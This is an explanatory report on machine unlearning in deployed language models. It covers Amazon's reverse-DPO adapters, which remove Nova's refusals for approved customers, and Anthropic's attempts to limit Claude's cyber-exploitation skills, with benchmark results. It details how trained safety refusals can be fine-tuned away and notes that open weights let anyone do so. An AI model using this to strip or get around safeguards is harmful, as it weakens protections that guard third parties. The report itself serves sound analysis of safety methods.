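# Whether machine unlearning is used in production language models

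## What counts as unlearning and what counts as evidence of its use

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour, or the effect of chosen data, without retraining the model from scratch. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data, and a company that had already trained a model on such data needed a way to comply without discarding the model. Since the arrival of large language models, researchers and policymakers have also proposed using unlearning to remove copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge.

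Judging by public evidence, companies have used a few unlearning-like methods in the models they serve to customers, but there is no established practice of removing individuals' data or hazardous knowledge this way. The clearest case comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, which offers approved customers a version of its Nova models that refuses fewer requests in sensitive areas. AWS engineers name unlearning as the technique in *Teaching models to forget*, but they use it to reduce refusals rather than to address privacy, the problem that started the field. Anthropic's April 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, mentions that the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, but does not name a method. Research on unlearning is far more extensive than its known use in these products, yet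 *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still places the field in its early stages and counts practical deployment among its unsolved problems.

How long the list is depends on what the word covers, and that in turn depends on what training does to a model.

### Why deleting a document leaves the model unchanged

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the model receives text in batches and predicts each next word. After every batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in a way that would have improved the predictions. A single document therefore changes an enormous number of weights, each by a tiny amount. Later documents change the same weights again, starting from the values the earlier ones left, so by the end of training no weight reflects only one document.

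Deleting a training document from the file store does not change the model's weights, which were fixed when training ended. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that an engineer can find and delete a record in a training dataset, as in a database, but cannot locate it in the finished weights.

Even measuring the trace one document leaves in a model takes a lot of computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which traces model answers back to training documents, describes the exact procedure as removing the document, retraining the model, and comparing the two sets of weights. The researchers used an approximation instead, and even that needed several simplifying assumptions to be feasible. For instance, they ignored every part of the network except one type of layer component.

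Facts add a further difficulty because models learn most of them from many documents. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of Joe Biden being the US president, which appears in news articles, books and casual messages. Removing the influence of one article would leave the fact in the model.

### Exact unlearning

The standard definition of unlearning compares the resulting model with a retrained one. Let D be the full training data and F the forget set, the examples whose effect the procedure should remove. The retain set is D without F. Unlearning is exact if the procedure produces the same model that training on the retain set alone would have produced.

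"The same" needs a precise definition because training involves chance. The order of the examples, for instance, varies from run to run, and two runs on identical data end with different weights. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore requires the unlearning procedure to have the same probability distribution over models as retraining, meaning the same possible models with the same probabilities. A few matching answers to test questions do not meet this condition.

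Retraining from scratch without F satisfies the definition trivially. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and Chandrasekaran, 2019) introduced a faster method called SISA. The engineer splits the training data into separate portions, trains one model on each, and combines their answers. When a deletion request arrives, only the model trained on the portion containing that data needs retraining. On simple tasks, deletion was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for one dataset and 2.45 times faster for another. On ImageNet, a harder image-classification task, it was 1.36 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy. The attraction, as Liu writes, is that the algorithm itself serves as the proof, because data that was never used to train a component cannot have influenced it.

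SISA is poorly suited to language models, which owe much of their ability to training one large network on all the data together. The developer must also plan for SISA before training begins, so nobody can apply it to a model that has already been trained, such as Llama 3 405B, an example from Bogen and colleagues. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge SISA-style approaches rarely practical for modern language models, citing the special training pipelines and extra storage they require.

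Approximate unlearning requires only that the altered model come close to the retrained one, within some tolerance and by some stated measure of distance. One popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a result reveals about any single record. It requires that no outcome be much more probable under unlearning than under retraining, or the reverse. Some methods have proofs of this kind, but Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all of them for older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers, and that they do not carry over directly to language models. In practice, approximate unlearning for language models means adjusting the weights until test results look right, usually with no guarantee.

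### Two approximate methods

The oldest approach for language models, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, written L, which is high when a text surprises the model and low when the model predicts it well. To unlearn, the engineer collects a sample of texts to forget and a sample to retain, and then trains the model further to minimise

−L(forget) + λL(retain).

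L(forget) is the loss on the forget texts. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression raises this loss and makes those texts less and less probable to the model. L(retain) is the loss on the retain texts, which training keeps low to preserve the model's other abilities. The engineer chooses the number λ, which sets how much weight preservation gets relative to forgetting. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a common variant in which the retain term instead penalises any difference between the new model's next-word probabilities and those of the original.

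The first term causes problems because a loss can rise without limit. The expression can keep falling long after the model has stopped reproducing the text, and the formula doesn't specify when to stop. Ren and colleagues report that gradient ascent is very sensitive to its settings and can badly damage a model's general performance. It can also make the target text too improbable. A model retrained without a given novel would still assign its sentences about the same probability as those of other novels, whereas gradient ascent may push that probability far lower. Later methods that treat forgetting as a matter of preferences between answers slow the damage to general performance, and Amazon based its Nova technique on these methods.

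Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, interferes with a model's internal workings rather than its predictions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A language model processes text in layers, and RMU works on the activations, the long list of numbers that each layer passes on for every token (a word or piece of a word).

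1. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one layer, and draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout. A scaling factor c sets how far to push along it.
2. For each token of a forget text, the forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations at that layer and the point c·u. Lowering this loss drives the activations towards a large, meaningless vector.
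3. For each token of a retain text, the retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations and those of the frozen copy. Lowering it keeps the processing of other texts as it was.
4. Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α plays the part that λ plays in gradient ascent. It changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

When a hazardous subject comes up, the later layers then receive input they cannot process. Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from GitHub as forget texts. They used Wikipedia articles as retain texts because they found that retain texts too close to the forbidden subject made the model relearn the knowledge.

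On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cyber questions, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but within that test, scores dropped sharply on ordinary virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the target. RMU remains a standard point of comparison, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both RMU and a refinement of it that adapts c to the size of the activations.

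How much knowledge RMU removes is less clear. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the missing answers in the altered model's activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also tried an automated attack, though on only two prompts. It extracted answers from the unmodified model in fewer than 50 steps but produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. Still, they conceded that a method that alters three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Later attempts to recover the knowledge have supported that caution.

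### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a group of machine-learning researchers, lawyers and policy specialists, argue that much confusion about unlearning comes from treating two goals as one, although a company can achieve either without the other. The first goal is removal, which eliminates the effect of particular training data on the weights. The second is suppression, which stops a system from producing particular content, regardless of what its weights contain.

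Removing data from a model's training set does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar output. An engineer could delete a phone number from the training data and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still produce that number because it learned from other examples how phone numbers look. Similarly, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained on images under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copies of Disney's artwork, yet it draws recognisable versions of Mickey Mouse because people had photographed the character and shared the photographs.

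Suppression fails in the opposite direction, since the information can remain in the weights and an unusual prompt can elicit it. Suppression can even require keeping the information. For example, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains information the model was supposed to lose.

Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, and think they more closely resemble alignment, which is training a model to behave as its developer wants. Ren and colleagues classify the same methods by their inventors' aims. They count gradient ascent as an attempt at removal and RMU as suppression, although they also review findings that many removal methods behave like suppression in practice. The inventor's aim doesn't matter to someone whose data a company has promised to erase, while suppression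 may be enough for a company that wants its model to give fewer dangerous answers.

### A narrow and a broad definition

Yoon and colleagues argue, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of a precisely specified forget set, judged against a model retrained without that set or a faithful approximation of one. Gradient ascent and RMU, as commonly used, would not qualify, because a low score on forbidden questions does not show how a retrained model would have answered them.

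In their best example, a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model, and must later unlearn them. The company could make its model decline every question in that dataset and report complete success, but any general improvement in mathematics gained from the solutions would remain. Under the narrow definition, the model must also lose that improvement, to the extent that a model retrained without the solutions would lack it. If a deleted fact also appears in other, legitimate documents, however, a correctly unlearned model should still know it.

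In the broad usage, which Yoon and colleagues catalogue and criticise, unlearning is any method that makes a model seem to forget. This includes lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling activations, overwriting one fact with another, training the model to say "I don't know", and adding filters that leave the weights unchanged. Benchmarks encourage this broad usage. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a written instruction instead of changing the weights, and on Li and colleagues' hazardous-knowledge questions the instruction came within 2% of SSD, an older unlearning method. RMU did much better than the instruction on biology and cyber questions, but if an instruction can match an unlearning method on a test, that test cannot by itself show that anything has been removed from the model.

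Some researchers reply that retraining a frontier model for comparison is infeasible, so a definition that depends on it is useless in practice. Yoon and colleagues answer that the difficulty of retraining does not change what a claim of unlearning means, and that a developer without a retrained model should say what it used instead or make a weaker claim. They are more open to keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided each qualifier has its own standard of proof.

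For the question of what companies do, neither extreme works well. The narrow definition excludes Amazon's Nova feature, for which AWS reports refusal rates and general skills with no retrained model as a reference. The broad one would make almost every chatbot an example of unlearning, since nearly all of them refuse something. It would also give one name to teaching a model to refuse and to teaching it to stop. A workable middle course counts any change to an already trained model that aims to remove the effect of chosen data, knowledge or behaviour, and then asks separately whether anyone has shown removal. The alternatives keep their own names and fall at different points in a model's life:

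- Before training, pretraining data filtering takes chosen material out of the dataset, so that the model never learns from it.
- During the later stages of training, refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests while the underlying knowledge stays in place.
- After training, a developer can retrain, which means discarding the old weights and starting again without the unwanted data, perhaps once a year for a whole batch of deletion requests, as Liu suggests.
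- Outside the model, an output filter blocks or alters particular content in the answers.

### Grading the evidence

Some companies describe their models in much more detail than others, so a fair comparison has to separate the kinds of public evidence. The documented cases fall into five grades of evidence.

1. Named use: a developer names an unlearning method in a model that it serves. Amazon's account of Nova belongs here.
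2. Unnamed reduction: a developer reports that it reduced a particular ability or body of knowledge, without naming the method. Anthropic's remark about Opus 4.7 is of this kind. The method might have been unlearning in the strict sense, a change to the training data, or something else.
3. Vendor claim: a company that sells unlearning says that it has deployed it for customers. The seller has an obvious interest in the claim, so it carries less weight until a customer confirms it or someone publishes tests.
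4. Research only: someone has built and tested an unlearned model, but there is no sign that anyone serves it to users. RMU's original experiments sit here, even though Li and colleagues proposed that companies apply the method before serving a model.
5. Stated non-use: a developer states that it does not use unlearning for some purpose. This is evidence against deployment, and is worth more than the absence of any statement.

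The grades cover whether unlearning is used, and a named use can still work badly. They also apply only to the model, which is one part of the system customers use. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that the document stores a chatbot searches, its saved memories of past conversations and its temporary caches can all hold information that an engineer has tried to remove from the model, and can bring it back. A good test result on the model's weights therefore doesn't show that a deletion request has succeeded across the product.

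Many models have no grade because their developers have not said whether they used unlearning. This silence is not good evidence of non-use, even in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, tests and safeguards, because developers choose what to include. Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.7 is a single parenthesis in its announcement, which would have seemed complete without it. The launch notice for Amazon's feature, AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), describes adjustable settings in four areas, which could describe either an external filter or a change to the model. Only the later technical post made clear which it was. Silence is not evidence that a developer is hiding something either, since engineers seldom list the methods they did not try.

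Testing a model from outside does not show whether its developer used unlearning. If the model cannot answer a question about a dangerous virus, the developer may have unlearned the subject, filtered it from the training data or trained the model to hide what it knows, or the model may never have learned it. If it does answer, an attempt at unlearning may have failed, or the fact may have survived in documents that nobody asked to remove. Even full access to the weights may not settle the question. Liu describes a result known as forging, in which two different datasets produce the same training steps and therefore the same final model, so the weights alone cannot prove that a given document was not used in training. The cases therefore rely mainly on what developers have chosen to document, and Amazon has documented the most.

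## Amazon Nova: unlearning refusals for approved customers

Nova is Amazon's family of AI models, which businesses use through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for running models. Nova models refuse requests that look harmful, including some that are legitimate. AWS gives the example of a security team that asks for a sample phishing email to train its staff. Media companies working on scripts with adult language and lawyers reviewing disturbing evidence can have the same problem.

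AWS's usual advice, given on the *Responsible use* page of the Nova user guide, is to reword the prompt. Its engineers concede in the technical post on unlearning that rewording has limits. Nova learns to refuse in the later stages of training, so the tendency is stored in its weights, and the engineers concluded that they could change it only by changing the model. AWS built a product on that idea, called Customizable Content Moderation Settings.

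### Who can change what

Customers cannot switch the settings on themselves. They need a business use that Amazon approves, and they apply through an AWS account manager or a support request. AWS published no criteria for approval in its launch notice or its technical post, and it named no customers there, so the scale of use is unknown. An approved customer can loosen refusals in four areas:

- Safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances.
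- Sensitive content, which covers profanity, nudity and bullying.
- Fairness, which covers bias and cultural considerations.
- Security, which covers malware and other malicious content.

AWS keeps some controls on for everyone, such as those that prevent harm to children or protect privacy, but it doesn't give a full list.

It is less clear which models the settings cover. When they launched on 21 October 2025, they applied to Nova Lite and Nova Pro in one AWS region, Northern Virginia. The user guide for the first generation of Nova still lists them under those two models. But the results AWS later published come from Nova 2 Lite, which it released six weeks after the launch. AWS's service card for that model, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, doesn't mention the settings, and neither does the feature list in AWS's *Nova 2 Lite*. AWS offers ready-made adapters for "Amazon Nova" without specifying a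 version. A customer approved for the older Nova Lite therefore can't assume that the published figures describe the model it receives.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported in July that Amazon had stopped prioritising most of the Nova family, including Premier and Omni, but still supported existing customers. Constantin did not name Lite or Pro among the affected models, and AWS lists Nova 2 Lite as active. In December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). An approval process would be much less effective for a model like Ergo, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away.

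### Direct preference optimization

Amazon's method, reverse direct preference optimization, builds on two others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, DPO, as a simpler way to train a model on human preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which people preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

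To write this down, let x be a prompt and y an answer to it. Define the log-ratio of an answer as

r(y) = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and θ is the set of weights that training adjusts. The reference probability, π_ref(y|x), comes from a frozen copy of the model made before this training began. The log-ratio is therefore zero at the start, and becomes positive if training makes the answer more probable or negative if less probable. All logarithms are natural.

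The DPO loss is

L(DPO) = −E[log σ(β·r(y_w) − β·r(y_l))].

The preferred answer is y_w, with w for "win", and the other is y_l, with l for "lose". E means the average over all the pairs in the training data. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The engineer chooses β, a positive number, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference copy during training. The loss falls as the log-ratio for y_w increases relative to the log-ratio for y_l.

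A developer can use DPO to teach a model to refuse dangerous prompts, with a polite refusal as the winning answer and a harmful reply as the losing one.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, turned DPO into an unlearning method by dropping the winner. Each example in the forget set supplies only an answer to avoid, y_f, and the loss becomes

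L(NPO) = −(2/β)·E[log σ(−β·r(y_f))].

The factor 2/β only rescales the loss. Minimising the loss makes the unwanted answer less probable, as gradient ascent does, but the push weakens as the probability falls. With β = 0.1, the push starts at the same strength as gradient ascent, then drops to 76% of that strength when the log-ratio reaches −5 and to about 1% at −50.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a collection of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to forget even a tenth of the collection without ruining the model. Methods based on NPO were the first to get reasonable results when forgetting half of it.

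AWS saw a drawback in using NPO to unlearn refusals. NPO trains the model away from refusing but doesn't train it toward any other answer, so a model that replaced every refusal with nonsense could achieve as low a loss as one that replaced them with useful answers.

### Reverse DPO

Amazon's engineers put a winner back. They pair each refusal, y_f, with a target answer, y_t, that carries out the request. In the notation above, the loss they describe is

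L(reverse DPO) = −E[log σ(β·r(y_t) − β·r(y_f))].

This is the DPO formula with different labels, and only the data is reversed. Nova's original training had favoured the safe response, which is now the losing one, and AWS chose the name for this reason.

For example, suppose β = 0.1. At the start, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. If training raises the target's log-ratio to +5 and lowers the refusal's to −5, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1, and the loss falls to −log σ(1) ≈ −log 0.731 ≈ 0.313.

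A log-ratio of +5 means that the whole target answer has become about 148 times as probable as before. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, an average increase of only about 10% per token is enough to produce this change in a 50-token answer.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it would also be 0.313 if the target's log-ratio fell to −5 and the refusal's to −15. Both answers would then be less probable than before, and the model would produce something else. AWS's training curves indicate that this didn't happen with reverse DPO. They track the "reward" of the target answer, which in DPO is β times its log-ratio. It kept rising under reverse DPO but kept falling under NPO.

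The same curves are AWS's main evidence that reverse DPO works better than NPO. Training accuracy approached 100% after about 30 steps of reverse DPO but barely moved under NPO. In preference training, accuracy normally means the share of pairs where the target has the higher log-ratio. AWS suggests that Nova's safety training was too strong for NPO to shift. But the comparison favours reverse DPO because both measures involve the target answer, and NPO doesn't train on target answers. A table of refusal rates after each method would have been more informative, but AWS published one only for reverse DPO.

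### From training to a customer's account

The production process has five steps:

1. Engineers collect prompts that represent the policy areas they want to loosen.
2. For each prompt, they generate a response to forget and a target response.
3. They train an adapter on these pairs with reverse DPO, leaving Nova's base weights fixed.
4. AWS shares the finished adapter with the approved customer, who copies it into their own account. It then appears in Bedrock as a custom model with its own identifier, and the customer sends it requests in the usual way.
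5. Whenever the customer uses that identifier, AWS applies output moderation that matches the approved areas.

The adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights. A LoRA leaves a grid unchanged and adds the output of a separate correction to the grid's output when the model runs. The correction is the product of two much thinner grids, so it takes far fewer numbers to store. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million weights, while a correction built from two grids 16 numbers wide needs about 131,000, less than 1% as many. AWS has not published the size of its adapters.

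Adapters make this kind of unlearning practical to sell because Amazon can keep one copy of Nova and attach a different adapter for each combination of approved areas, instead of training and storing a full model for every customer. Other customers use the unmodified model. Removing an adapter restores Nova's original refusals.

The matching moderation in the fifth step is necessary because the weights are only one source of refusals. According to the Nova 2 Lite service card, the system filters each prompt before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. Without an adjustment, the output filter could block an answer that the adapter makes possible. AWS mentions adjusting the output filter but doesn't say what happens to the prompt filter.

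### What the tests found

AWS compared Nova 2 Lite with and without the adapter. Its main measure was the deflection rate, the percentage of prompts the model refuses to answer.

| Test prompts | Refused without adapter | Refused with adapter | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86.51% | 32.77% | −53.74 |
| Security | 91.61% | 45.73% | −45.88 |
| Sensitive content | 79.02% | 33.58% | −45.44 |
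| Fairness | 51.84% | 23.83% | −28.01 |
| Red-team prompts | 98.10% | 47% | −51.10 |

General skills declined only slightly. The score for instruction following fell from 94.12% to 92.57%, for mathematics from 86.40% to 85.20%, and for writing Python code from 74.80% to 73%. These scores are good evidence that the model kept the three skills, but they don't measure which parts of the network the adapter affects, so they can't establish AWS's conclusion that the method altered only the parameters responsible for Nova's safety training.

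Refusals fell sharply, but the customised model still declined between a quarter and nearly half of the prompts in every category. AWS does not explain the remaining refusals. Some of those prompts may have touched on the fixed controls, in which case refusing was correct, or the training may have been incomplete.

The deflection rate is also imprecise because it counts every refusal, justified or not, while the problem AWS describes is "over-deflection", meaning refusals of legitimate requests. It doesn't measure the quality of the answers that replaced the refusals. The same behaviour can also count as a success or a failure, depending on the purpose. In the service card, AWS reports as an achievement that Nova 2 Lite gave safe responses to over 98% of some 6,400 prompts designed to provoke harmful ones.

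With the adapter, Nova answered more than half of the red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke a model into harmful output. AWS doesn't say whether the prompts it answered all fell within areas that a customer had permission to open, as Amazon intended. If some fell outside, the adapter weakened protections that it should have left alone.

AWS also did not publish a test of its claim that the customised model behaves identically to the original in areas the customer has not opened. The published results appear to come from one adapter that loosened all four areas together. A better test would open only one area, such as security, and check whether refusals in the other three were unchanged. AWS gives no figures for the controls on child safety and privacy with the adapter attached. It also does not report the number of prompts, how it decided what counted as a refusal, or whether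 the filters were running during the tests.

### Whether the label fits

AWS calls reverse DPO a "novel unlearning technique". Whether it counts as unlearning depends partly on how the term is defined, which is disputed, and partly on features specific to the Nova case.

Amazon's method has some claim to be called unlearning, because it tries to undo something that training put into the model. Nova learned to refuse through safety training, and the adapter is meant to make it behave, in chosen areas, more as if that training had not happened. Supplying a replacement answer doesn't disqualify the method, since Zhang and colleagues list several earlier unlearning techniques that do the same, such as training a model to give invented details in place of true ones or to reply "I don't know". The behaviour to be forgotten is also fairly well defined, and AWS measured both the forgetting and the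 effect on other skills, as unlearning researchers do.

The main objection to calling reverse DPO unlearning is that it is ordinary fine-tuning towards a new preference. AWS has shown customers how to train Nova Micro, a small model in the family, with standard DPO on an existing set of preferences, and it calls that customization. If swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns the same procedure into unlearning, then a chatbot trained to be formal and later retrained to be chatty has unlearned formality, and the word "unlearning" adds little to "fine-tuning".

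A second objection is that AWS had no retrained model to compare with, though it might be possible to make one without repeating pretraining. Since Nova learned to refuse after pretraining, Amazon could take the model from before safety training, repeat the later stages without the refusal examples for the chosen areas, and count how often the result still refused. If that model refused about a third of the safety prompts, the adapter's 32.77% would be a close match. If it refused 5%, the adapter would have left much of the trained refusal in place.

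The adapter counteracts whatever makes Nova refuse, but leaves it in the base weights, which are unchanged. In the terms of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, this is closer to suppression than removal, although what it suppresses is a safeguard.

Still, approved customers use the base model and the adapter together, and that combination refuses far less than the original model. Amazon changed a trained model to remove a learned behaviour, and it serves the result. If unlearning is defined to cover behaviour as well as data, Nova is a case of approximate unlearning in production, though the effect is partial and removal of the behaviour has not been demonstrated.

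### Why the method does not show that knowledge can be erased

Amazon's result doesn't carry over to removing dangerous knowledge or personal data, because reverse DPO relies on the model still having the knowledge. Nova can write the phishing email with the adapter attached because it already knew how and had learned to refuse. An engineer trying to erase a subject wants the opposite, a model that cannot answer questions about it however someone asks.

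A Nova customer who has asked for fewer refusals also has no reason to try to bring them back, so the change only has to last through normal use. Erasing knowledge has to work even when users try to recover it with unusual prompts or, if they have the weights, with further training. Partial erasure is also much less useful than a partial reduction in refusals. A customer can accept a model that still refuses a third of its safety prompts, since it used to refuse most of them. If a model still disclosed a person's address in a third of the conversations where someone asked for it, the erasure would have failed.

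Even an adapter that worked perfectly would be a poor way to delete personal data. The base weights, which other customers would still use, would still contain the data, and anyone able to detach the adapter could recover it. Easy reversal is useful for Amazon's content settings, but a deletion request is meant to remove data permanently.

According to its technical report on the Nova 2 models, Amazon used Li and colleagues' hazardous-knowledge questions, among other tests, to assess whether the models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon concluded that the models remained below its threshold for critical risk. It describes no attempt to unlearn the knowledge that the questions test.

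## Claude models: limiting cyber skills during training

The closest public example of a leading developer weakening a dangerous skill inside a model it serves comes from Anthropic's Claude models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, through its Project Glasswing programme, and said it would try new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. Claude Opus 4.7, released to the public on 16 April, was the first such model.

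### What Anthropic disclosed about Opus 4.7

In its launch announcement for Opus 4.7, Anthropic described the model as less advanced at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. It said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" these capabilities, which implies reducing cyber skills while leaving other abilities roughly unchanged. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't name the method, give the size of the effect, or say whether the efforts worked.

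It is easy to read more into this than Anthropic wrote. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, reported that the company claimed to have used "new techniques", under a headline saying that it had "toned down" the model. Anthropic had claimed only an experiment, and its wording fits at least three methods:

- Anthropic may have left material out, either by filtering security texts from the training data or by dropping cyber exercises from the later stages of training.
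- It may have changed the rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A developer could give no points for a working exploit, or deduct some. This may teach the model not to try, while leaving it able to succeed.
- It may have used unlearning, by taking a version of the model that already had the skill and training it on a forget set, as RMU does.

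Omission seems the most likely explanation, because Anthropic later said it had left cyber tasks out of the training of the next two Opus models. But it didn't say the same about Opus 4.7, and "reduce" is an odd word for never teaching something. The phrase "during its training" fits a separate unlearning step less well, though it doesn't rule one out.

Test scores give only a rough idea of the effect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's system card, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic rated Opus 4.7's cyber skills as "roughly similar" to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw in a real program when given a description of it, the score slipped from 74% to 73%, even though Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering. A selective reduction in cyber skills would produce that pattern.

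If the experiment did limit cyber skills, it didn't limit all of them. In a test on the Firefox browser, the share of attempts that got partway to an exploit rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, gives the Opus 4.7 figure as 35.2%, which is still a large increase.

To measure the effect properly, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a model trained the same way but without the experiment. Neither the announcement nor thezvi's account of the cyber results mentions such a model. Opus 4.7 is a weak example of an unnamed reduction because Anthropic reported an attempt but no result.

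### Leaving a skill untaught

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July 2026, says the company "intentionally avoided training" the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 in May.

Unlearning removes skills from the weights of a model that has already learned them, whereas omission leaves those skills out of training, so there is no forget set and no earlier, more skilled model to test against.

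Anthropic left out cyber tasks, but Opus 5 could still learn cyber skills from the rest of its training. It learned from a broad mix of public internet text, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 mentions filtering the training data but not filtering out security material. The model also became much better at programming, which overlaps heavily with hacking. For example, a programmer who traces a crash to a mistake in handling memory has done much of the work of finding a security flaw.

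Anthropic acknowledges this overlap and attributes whatever cyber skill Opus 5 has to general improvement. It made the same point about Sonnet 5, a less capable model, writing that any cyber skill probably emerged from general ability and not from targeted training.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The Opus 5 system card compares the model with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It distinguishes between finding a flaw in code and exploiting it, as does the research group Epoch AI in its analysis of the Mythos models. An exploit turns a flaw that might otherwise only crash a program into a way to read secrets or take control.

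Anthropic's main test of both skills together is OSS-Fuzz, named after a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. For each of about 830 targets, the model receives a fully patched program and a place to input data, with no hint about where a flaw might be. The model scores 0.2 for causing a memory-safety crash, more for gaining greater control over the program's memory, and 1.0 for a control-flow hijack, which lets an attacker choose what the program does next.

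Opus 5 scored above zero, meaning it found a flaw, on 79.4% of targets, and Mythos 5 did so on 80%. But Opus 5 reached the full score, meaning a hijack, on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. That is about one in every 165 targets where Opus 5 found a flaw, and about one in 51 for Mythos 5.

Those counts are small. If the two models were equally likely to produce each of the 17 hijacks, chance would give a split this uneven about 5% of the time. The Firefox test provides firmer evidence. In this test, the model starts with crashes that an earlier Claude model found and must write a program that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so a successful program would not be enough to attack an ordinary Firefox user.

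The table lists the models in order of release and gives their results with safeguards off. ExploitBench, in the last column, tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Models earn up to 16 points for showing the abilities an attacker would need along the way.

| Model (2026) | OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | OSS-Fuzz: full score | Firefox: working exploits | ExploitBench: average points |
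|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 5.56 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 80% | 13 | 88.4% | 10.80 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 10.14 |

### How far omission held the skill back

Some outside readers attribute the gap in cyber skills between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 to Anthropic's training choice. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* attributes the model's weakness at cyber offence partly to the avoided training. The test results give this some support. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests and finds flaws about as often, but it is worse at exploiting them. Ordinary programming rarely requires exploitation skills, so they should be the skills most likely to be limited by leaving out cyber training.

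Still, this is not a controlled comparison, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and Opus 5 sells for half the price. Other differences between them may explain some of the gap, and the launch post doesn't claim that omission caused it.

Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is more revealing, because Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both. In two months, the share of Firefox attempts that produced a working exploit rose from 8.8% to 52.4%. On ExploitBench, the number of complete exploits, which let an attacker run any code, rose from 2 to 99. General improvement was enough to produce these gains. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had considered too risky for general release three months earlier. The two scores come from slightly different test runs, but Opus 4.8 was tested in both and its average barely changed.

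The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an even smaller gap. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks, and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended company networks from the inside. Opus 5 completed the whole attack on one network in 8 of 10 attempts. The networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attackers have less need to invent new exploits. Being worse at writing exploits may therefore do little to stop a model from carrying out ordinary attacks.

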